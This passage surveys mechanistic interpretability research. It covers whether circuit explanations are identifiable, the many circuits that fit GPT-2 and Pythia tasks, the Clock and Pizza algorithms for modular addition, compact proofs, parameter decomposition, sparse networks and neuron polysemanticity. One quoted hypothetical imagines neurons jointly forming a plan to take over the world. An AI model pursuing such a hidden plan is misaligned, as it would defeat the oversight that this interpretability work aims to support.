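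*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example of an explanation that the usual test can't identify. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it. The output is 1 if at least one of A and B is 1, so it always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it.

The usual test sets every node outside the circuit to 0 and checks the output. The first two columns of results in this table show that test, and the last two show what happens when a researcher sets one node to 1 while X is 0.

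| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither node | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits pass the usual test. Choosing the smallest rules out the circuit with both nodes and leaves a tie between the other two. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. Intervening on single nodes does decide among the three, because only the circuit with both nodes gives the network's answer every time. These are interchange interventions, because they set a node to 1, the value it has on the other input.

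The paper generalises this example. An explanation e has to answer a set of questions about the network, such as what the output would be if A were 1. Its error is:

L(e) = the average, over the questions, of the difference between e's answer and the network's answer

An explanation is identifiable if it alone has the lowest error. If at least one candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can only reduce the number that do, and dropping questions can only increase it.

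In this example, the only remaining circuit is the whole network, so the researcher gets a unique answer by giving up on simplifying. The interventions that would separate the candidate circuits were also obvious. In a large network, where different routes may matter for different inputs, nobody knows in advance which interventions to try.

### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

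One study ran every possible circuit in a network on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits got every answer right. It then interpreted each of these 85 by assigning a logic gate to every neuron, in any way consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can be any number, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Someone who counts any activation above 0.5 as a 1 will say the neuron computes "or", while someone who sets the threshold at 1.5 will say it computes "and".

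Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and tried every group of neurons as a possible location for each intermediate step. They found 159 alignment maps under which every interchange intervention had the predicted effect, including some for each algorithm. These maps only assign ranges of activations to 0 and 1, so the result doesn't depend on the powerful maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem.

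When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the researchers searched only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which suggests that a network trained on more tasks has less room for alternative circuits. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

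These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A neuron that adds its inputs carries the information for both "or" and "and", so both interpretations can be true of it. Two circuits also count as incompatible even if they differ by only one neuron. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit can get them all right fairly easily. But the 159 maps passed a much stricter test, and they still include two different algorithms.

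Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers can use simplicity to choose between the candidates, and ask why anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. When an automated method finds a small circuit in a large model, researchers also usually can't rule out a smaller one. In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed that many versions of the search for circuits are computationally intractable, meaning that the time needed can grow far too quickly with the size of the network. These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be easier.

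### Two circuits with 4% in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used the search method DiscoGP to find a circuit for the indirect-object task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit had to work with all other connections set to zero.

The first circuit had 1,158 connections and the second had 1,289. Both chose the right name every time, yet they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appeared in either circuit. The researchers got similar results on eight other tasks, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

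Chen and colleagues found 20 circuits for the indirect-object task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Only 11 connections appeared in all 20. The researchers conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core. But those 11 connections alone achieved over 90% accuracy, so the circuits have more in common than one would expect from so few shared connections.

Three of the 11 form a single path from the input, through the first MLP and one attention head, to the output. This path alone produced the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues labelled Negative Name Mover Heads, which suppress the names they attend to. Because everything that would direct its attention is set to zero, the head may attend to all the words about equally, and so suppress "John" twice and "Mary" only once. If so, the path gets the right answer in a way that the intact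 network probably doesn't.

The full network can work without any one of these three connections, but its accuracy fell to about 31% when the researchers removed two. Removing all three from the circuits they had already found cut the average accuracy to 52.3%. When they barred the search from using the three, it found no circuit above 80% accuracy. They found good circuits without the three connections only after splitting the task by which name comes first. That makes the task much easier, because if the right name always comes first, a circuit can give the first name without detecting any repetition. So the three connections may still be hard to replace for the task as a whole.

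### Why there are so many

Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, circuits with little overlap must exist. If each connection contributes separately to the network's final scores, a circuit's result is roughly the sum of its connections' contributions. There are so many possible circuits that many of these sums must be nearly equal.

In a hypothetical network, 30 connections can form 2³⁰ circuits, or about 1.07 billion. If each connection contributes between −1 and 1, every circuit's total lies between −30 and 30. That range contains only 60,000 intervals of width 0.001, so each interval holds nearly 18,000 circuits on average. Totals in the same interval differ by at most 0.001, which won't change the answer if the network scores the right answer well above the others.

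The proof assumes that contributions approximately add up, which may not hold when a researcher removes thousands of connections, since each removal also changes what later components receive. The proof also doesn't show that the network contains several separate mechanisms. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found could be parts of one mechanism spread over many connections, just as a single petition that needs 10 signatures and gets 40 contains four separate groups that would each have been enough.

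How many circuits fit also depends on what the search has to preserve. Chen and colleagues ran another method, Edge Pruning, with two goals. When circuits had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word, any two of them shared at least 34% of their connections. When they only had to score the right name higher, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. This is consistent with the rule that fewer circuits fit when they have to match more of the network's behaviour.

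Some of the variation comes from arbitrary details of the search. ACDC, another automated method, checks connections one at a time and drops those that barely affect the output. Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it checked the heads within each layer, which should make no difference if there is one circuit to find. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in every run.

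### Are different circuits interchangeable?

Two studies seem to disagree about whether circuits with different connections do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) say in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the circuits they studied do. Mahale (2026) says in *Explanation Multiplicity* that the circuits he studied don't, and presents this as a reply to their paper.

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which the model should predict D after a sequence like "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different ranges overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, depending on the model. This was slightly less than the overlap between circuits for the same range. Someone comparing only the connections might conclude that models process rare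 and common words differently.

To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections that appeared in only one, and measured how much this helped on each kind of word. In the largest model, the additions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the words they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other words was between 81% and 97% of the gain on the words the connections came from, so connections that seemed to be for rare words were nearly as useful for common ones.

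In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy. Interchange interventions on the full models supported this result. When the researchers swapped activations between sequences of rare and common words, the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time in those four models.

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In the six that used different components for the two rules, connections found for one rule didn't help with the other.

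For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Mahale varied the method instead of the words. He varied seven choices that a researcher has to make, including the type of ablation and the measure of success, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on a sentence 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015.

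The two studies use different measurements. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compare average accuracy on different kinds of input, while Mahale uses kappa to compare results on individual sentences. Two circuits that each get 90% of rare words and 90% of common words right are interchangeable by the first measure, but if they miss different words, their agreement by the second may be no better than chance.

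Bayat Makou and colleagues do report agreement on individual examples, which was between 78% and 93% in the four larger models. But their circuits in those models had average accuracies between 88% and 96%, and accurate circuits agree often even if their errors are unrelated. For two circuits with the same accuracy a, the agreement expected by chance is:

a² + (1 − a)²

By chance, two circuits that are each right 88% of the time would agree on 79% of examples, and two that are each right 96% of the time would agree on 92%. The reported agreement is about the same. Mahale's most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences, and his kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. The two studies may have found much the same thing about agreement on individual examples.

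Unrelated errors would make sense if most of a circuit's errors come from ablating the rest of the network. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that ablation is the main source, since the circuits they tested rarely reproduced the network's mistakes on the indirect-object task.

Mahale's pooled figures overstate how much his circuits differ. A third of them had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing between two names. Their disagreements are therefore weak evidence about whether two good circuits are interchangeable. Differences in size also limit overlap. About 18% of his pairs match a circuit of 10 connections with one of 10,000, and such a pair can't overlap by more than 0.1%. Mahale acknowledges that differences in size distort several of his pooled results.

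Neither study shows that a network has several independent ways of doing its task. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence directly supports only the claims that repeated searches give different circuits and that different circuits can perform equally well.

They also found that accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when they kept every connection leaving a component in the shared core, instead of only the connections that ACDC had selected. A researcher who tests whole components might therefore find one successful circuit where a researcher who tests connections finds many incomplete ones.

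### Three answers

Realists can say that the mechanism includes all the routes. On this view, an account of the network with two copies is incomplete if it mentions only A, because A and B both carry the input to the output. *Dead Salmons* points out that realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, but it doesn't argue that they should give up realism. Many circuits may pass a test because the test is weak, so their passing doesn't show that there are many true mechanisms.

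This answer makes the realist account somewhat less simple. Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits had about 930 connections each on average, but together they used 7,382, or 23% of the network's connections. Realists can't just count all of these connections as the mechanism, because some circuits may work only when the rest of the network is off. The results also weaken the no-miracles argument, which depends on wrong explanations rarely passing tests.

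Pragmatists can accept any circuit that serves its purpose. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. For many uses, it doesn't matter which formulation a physicist picks.

But some uses depend on which circuit is chosen. In the network with two copies, someone who knows only the circuit with A and removes A to disable the behaviour will find that nothing changes. Other uses require different people to reach the same answer. Mahale considers the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. He turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the behaviour was distributed. Two choices of method led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from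 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, to late layers.

Much of this instability comes from circuit size. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, the share of cases in which two auditors would contradict each other falls to 27%, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same size. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and had not yet run a planned replication on a second model. A pragmatist therefore has a practical reason to care about identifiability, at least for this use.

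On the middle position, a researcher can claim to have explained only what the successful circuits share. The circuits with A and with B have no node in common, but both carry a copy of the input to the output. In Woodward's terms, once we know that at least one node carries the copy, it is irrelevant to the output which node does. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits share more than that, since the connections that appeared in every condition included most of the known copying mechanism, which relies on previous-token heads and induction heads.

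However, researchers have to decide how widely a connection must be shared to count. In the largest model, the connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those found in at least three recovered nearly all of it. Similarities between circuits may also reflect the method used to find the circuits rather than the network.

### Matching claims to evidence

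The *Dead Salmons* paper takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks, which is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. If B random networks give B scores, the probability of doing as well as the trained network by chance is approximately:

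p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, of which three match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper tried this on probing. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. Much of the information was presumably already in the words and survived being passed through random layers.

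Such a comparison would be useful for Chen and colleagues' method, since a search over 32,491 connections might assemble a working circuit that training never produced. But it can't distinguish between two circuits that both beat the random networks. Researchers then have to either run more interventions to choose between them or report every circuit that fits, as the *Dead Salmons* paper recommends whenever the evidence doesn't single one out. The paper also recommends that researchers state which questions, candidates and measure of error they chose, because a convenient choice can make a favoured explanation come out best.

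Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches for each condition and keeping the connections that most of them find. They also recommend testing each circuit on the other conditions before claiming that two circuits work differently. Mahale proposes that official documents accept a claim only if a large enough share of defensible methods leads to it, such as 80% or 95%. His most common claim, at 41%, fails even the loosest version of this rule. The rule measures agreement, not truth, so a claim could pass because all the methods share a bias.

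Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should claim only what their evidence supports. Recording activations shows which components are associated with a behaviour. Ablations and swaps show how particular changes affect a chosen measure, on average, over the inputs tested. Neither shows what the model would have done on a given input after a change that nobody made. In the network with two copies, ablating B supports the claim that A is enough to produce the output. To test whether the network relies on A alone, a researcher would also have to ablate A, and would find that the output stays the same.

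## Whether a simple account can be derived from the weights

Most of the disagreement over circuits would disappear if researchers could derive a short account from a network's weights and show that it matches them. Such an account would be true, easy to use, and supported even for inputs that nobody has run. Researchers have come closest in very small networks that do arithmetic.

### Addition on a clock

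Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. The networks first memorised their training examples and only much later began to get new sums right, a delay known as grokking. The researchers then worked out the algorithm the networks had learned and described the result as full reverse engineering.

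The algorithm places the numbers on a circle and adds angles. A frequency, w, sets how far round the circle each number is from the one before. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) lays out the steps, which the network carries out for several frequencies at once:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b.
2. Combine them with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
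3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value.

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees. For 8 + 6, the first step gives a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87 for the 8 (at 240 degrees), and −1 and 0 for the 6 (at 180 degrees). The second step gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, where the 2 is.

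With only this frequency, the right answer barely wins, because 1 and 3 both score 0.87. A second frequency, with 150 degrees between one number and the next, gives it a clearer lead:

| Distance from the right answer | Score at 30 degrees | Score at 150 degrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
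| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The problem is worse with 113 numbers because the neighbours of the right answer would score more than 0.998 at the lowest frequency. The main network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

Much of their evidence came from the weights. The weights that encode the inputs form a table with a row for each number. The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to this table and found that a handful of frequencies made up nearly all of it. The weights that produce the final scores used the same frequencies. Neither finding depends on which sums the network was given. The researchers also removed frequencies from the running network to confirm which ones it needed. Because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, they could test the network on all of them, which is impossible for a model that takes English sentences as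 input.

Nanda and colleagues also used the account to measure how much of the algorithm the network had learned at each point in training. The network's performance on new sums improved suddenly, but it had been learning the algorithm gradually, and in the last stage it lost what it had memorised.

### What the account left out

The circles in the weights also fit a second algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), call the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza. A Pizza network finds the point halfway between the two numbers and doubles its direction. On a clock face, the point halfway between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7, and 7 + 7 = 14, which is 2 on the clock. This fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 8 and 2, because the halfway point is the centre, which has no direction. With 113 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but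 some pairs come close. For those pairs, the network has to rely on other frequencies, at which the two numbers are in different places.

A Pizza network's confidence in its answer therefore depends on how far apart the two numbers are, while a Clock network's doesn't. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as width and attention strength varied. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. Finding circles in the weights shows how a network stores numbers but doesn't establish that it uses the Clock to add them.

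Neither account fully explained how the MLP does its part. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which only replaces negative values with zero, and it isn't obvious how such neurons could do trigonometry. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues answered this for Pizza networks in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They showed that the MLP approximates an integral, the area under a curve, much as students do when they add up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. In a simplified form, the integral is:

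∫ ReLU(A cos(θ + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ |A| cos(w(a + b − c))

Here θ = w(a + b)/2, A = cos(w(a − b)/2), and φ runs once round the circle, with each neuron at its own value of φ. The right-hand side is the Clock's score multiplied by ⅔ |A|. Since |A| is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite, the formula also explains the Pizza's weakness on those inputs. The formula assumes that the neurons' values of φ are spread fairly evenly round the circle, which researchers can check in the weights.

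The two algorithms may also be more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks share a single, more abstract algorithm, although earlier studies had found different circuits and very different numbers of frequencies. If that is right, an abstract account can be true of both kinds of network while leaving out how each computes its answer. Someone who wants to know which sums a network is least sure of would still need the more specific account.

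Modular multiplication shows that a network can look complicated because researchers describe it in the wrong terms. Fourier analysis of networks trained on this task found that their weights used every frequency, and researchers concluded that the algorithm was different from the one for modular addition and harder to interpret. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this analysis used a Fourier transform suited to addition. With one suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. For example, if numbers wrap around at 7, then 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5.

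Changing the description in this way is much safer than searching for a flexible alignment map, which can make almost any algorithm fit. The transform comes from the mathematics of multiplication, and researchers did not adjust it to fit the network. But they knew which mathematics to try because they had chosen the task, and nobody has a similar theory of choosing the next word.

### Turning an account into a proof

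In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proposed measuring how much of a network an account explains by using the account to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good account should allow a short proof and a bound close to the true accuracy.

The networks take a short list of numbers and output the largest. Each has a single attention head and no MLP. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Four numbers with 64 possible values each make 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works.

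A shorter proof uses the account to avoid running the model on every list. For a given largest number, the researchers calculate from the weights the most attention that the other numbers could draw away from it, and the most that imperfect copying could help a wrong answer. If the right answer would still score highest, the proof counts every list covered by that calculation as correct. It counts any list it can't settle as wrong. If the account misdescribes the head, the worst-case estimates have to cover more of the head's behavior, so the proof settles fewer lists.

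Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts gave tighter guarantees. This makes the effect of an account's omissions measurable, because anything the account ignores must either lengthen the proof or weaken the guarantee.

The main obstacle was a problem called compounding structureless errors. A description of the pattern in a set of weights differs slightly from the weights themselves, and these small differences have no pattern of their own. A proof has to allow for their worst combination. Suppose the right answer leads by 3, and 100 of these differences can each change the lead by up to 0.05. If their signs are random, they typically change the lead by about 0.5 in total, and the right answer stays ahead. But if they all reduced the lead, they could reduce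 it by 5, so the proof can't show that the network gets this answer right. In a network with several steps, the errors at one step also affect the next.

A weak guarantee may therefore mean either that the account is wrong or that the proof is too pessimistic. A strong guarantee is good evidence only about accuracy, and doesn't show that the account predicts which mistakes the network makes. The networks were also tiny. The MLP made proofs much harder until Yip and colleagues, including Gross, used the integral to bound what the MLP does without checking every input.

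### Splitting the weights into parts

For arithmetic, researchers could guess which patterns to look for. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find a network's parts without such a guess. Most methods look for patterns in activations, but this one splits up the weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). The parts must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few parts as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible.

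The first requirement is that the parts together leave nothing out. It is hard to decide which parts an input needs. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. An ablation test that removes both would leave the score unchanged, which would suggest that the network uses neither. A search over many parts may find combinations that cancel out in this way, and so produce a small circuit that gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

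*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) deals with this by weakening parts at random instead of removing them completely. It gives each part an importance g for each input, from 0 to 1, and multiplies the part by:

g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number from 0 to 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. The network's output must stay about the same whatever the random numbers are. In the example, keeping 20% of the first part and 90% of the second changes the score by 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, so the method can't treat both as unimportant.

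The developers have since replaced random choices with adversarial ones. During training, an adversarial search looks for the most damaging way to weaken the supposedly unimportant parts. It must apply the same choice to a whole batch of inputs, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in particular inputs and make even a faithful account fail. Wang and colleagues used a similar search to find gaps in the indirect-object circuit, but this one shapes the account as well as testing it.

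Parameter decomposition still depends on a choice of what counts as simple, and someone has to work out what each part does. Early tests used small artificial networks in which the researchers already knew the right parts. The developers have since applied the method to language models, where they noticed that pruning can make cancelling errors look like small circuits. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts that no single tool will prove best. He expects parameter decomposition to be useful for attention, and thinks MLPs are already fairly easy to study without it.

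### Training networks to have few connections

Researchers can train a network that is simpler to begin with, instead of simplifying an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues forced most of the weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the network for each task by searching for a small set of components, or nodes, that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value.

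The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary networks that predicted text equally well, and some were simple enough to describe completely. For example, the network has to close a quotation in Python code with the same mark that opened it, single or double. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal to copy its type.

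The researchers also found a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. From this simple account, they correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Gao wants interpretability to provide this kind of prediction about unusual inputs.

These networks are less capable than ordinary ones given the same amount of computation, and the researchers couldn't keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The results also depend on the pruning, which may not find the circuit that the network uses.

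### Pruning for a task the network never learned

Jacob Drori, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the main experiments and got broadly similar results. Sparse networks gave smaller circuits on two of his three tasks, and they looked interpretable. He tested whether the circuits matched what the networks were doing and found four kinds of mismatch.

One test compared pruning on a real task and a nonsense task. The real task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita left," with "she", or with "he" after a man's name. In the nonsense task, the right continuation was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The network had no reason to have learned this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which is somewhat reassuring. But both circuits are very small, so finding a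 small circuit that does a task is weak evidence that the network already had a mechanism for it. Earlier researchers had also found circuits for image tasks in networks with random weights.

Drori also found that a circuit could skip a step the network relied on. In the full network, one attention head looks back from the end of the phrase to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the pruning had kept only nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole phrase picked up the name. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full network finds the name.

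Some nodes behaved differently in the pruned circuit than in the full network. One was active for women's names in the circuit and for men's names in the full network. Another separated questions from statements, but only after pruning. The weights between the remaining nodes were the same in both versions, but pruning changed the input each node received from the rest of the network. Someone could therefore read the weights inside a circuit correctly and still misdescribe a node's role in the full network.

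The last test compared circuits on new inputs. The network was given phrases such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and had to continue with "him", matching the first name. Drori pruned using only phrases with one man and one woman, on which a circuit can be right by either of two rules, matching the gender of the first name or choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule always fails on phrases with two men or two women. The full network was right for 89% of the mixed phrases and 81% of the others, so it can't have relied on the second rule.

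Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points and kept the 77 runs that did well on mixed phrases. The resulting circuits varied widely on the other phrases, and many gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. All 77 circuits were good by the score that had guided the pruning, but many misrepresented the network's behavior out of distribution.

These results count against some of Gao and colleagues' findings more than others. Drori replaced the removed nodes with zeros instead of the averages Gao's team used, because zeros gave smaller circuits. He later thought averages might have been more faithful, though the circuits would then have needed about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. He also found that a rescaling step late in the network helps pruned circuits by amplifying their weak signals. When he fixed the scale at the full network's values,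 the circuits got larger. They generalised better in his larger network but worse in his smaller one.

Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault, and that his results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. The prediction about long lists suggests that some of these circuits are real. His tests do undermine the comparison of circuit sizes, because a method that rewards small circuits can favour unfaithful ones. He wants researchers to find a better test of faithfulness, change the pruning to meet it, and then check whether sparse networks still have smaller circuits.

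### Whether neurons are already simple enough

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that none of this special preparation may be necessary. Many researchers had given up on describing single neurons because a neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that networks have more concepts than neurons and so pack unrelated ones together. Cammarata says that he and others misread the main evidence for superposition.

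Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now describes it as detecting a pointed V shape. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, so "V shape" covers cases that "cats and cars" would get wrong. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision of the essay, which clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

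Cammarata thinks neurons usually acquire new meanings by branching out from old ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved design, keeping its size and training images the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and says the numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

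Many people compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the two aren't directly comparable. The older figure is for a different model, GPT-2 XL, and a different test. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, the 1.7% is the share of neurons (5,203 out of about 307,000) for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activations. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if nobody can describe the meaning precisely enough to predict its activations. Cammarata has since examined a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons and judged that about 70% have one main meaning. This figure is for the same model as the 1.7% but still comes from a different test.

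Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that understanding each neuron separately doesn't guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks.

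On 10 November, Goodfire published the technical paper that the essay had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations each time the model ran, its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Different activations are weak on different inputs, so this doesn't show that the model could do without 92% of its neurons. The 2.9% is also an average, and losses on particular tasks could be larger.

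They then tested short descriptions of neurons, written by AI agents. Another model used a description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because random text will seldom mention what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones predicted from its description. When the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection, which suggests that the descriptions can hold beyond the examples used to build them.

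Tigges and colleagues claim less than the essay's title suggests. They say that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions that a short description can capture, and that some neurons really are polysemantic. Their results are most informative about strong activations. The weak ones are like the leftover errors that made compact proofs difficult, since each may be negligible but nobody has shown that their combined effect always is.

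A neuron can also look confusing because researchers describe what activates it instead of what it does. In Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron helps produce the word "John" in answers about both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention "John". *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined neurons' outputs instead and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

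To answer Nanda's worry, researchers need to explain how neurons work together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that recur across many prompts, without deciding beforehand what the groups should do. In one case, the researchers removed all MLP activity in six layers except that of six neurons and four others that are always active, and the model's prediction stayed largely the same. But many prompts remained unexplained, perhaps because the model doesn't use a small group of neurons for them. One of the developers of parameter decomposition suspects, but has not checked, that some recent neuron circuits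 work because errors cancel out.

Unlike the account of modular addition, most of these descriptions start from what neurons do on particular texts. The weights help show how neurons are connected, but nobody can use them to check a description against every possible input. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) therefore asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to make the model misbehave.

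## Whether an account must be faithful to be useful

Nobody can check an account of a large network against every possible input, but many jobs may not need the account to be accurate on all of them. People might use an account to predict what a network will do, change it, detect something hidden in it, or understand it, and each use requires the account to be right about different things.

| Use | What success requires |
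|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | The outputs the account implies match the network's outputs on those inputs |
| Editing or steering | The change has the intended effect and few others |
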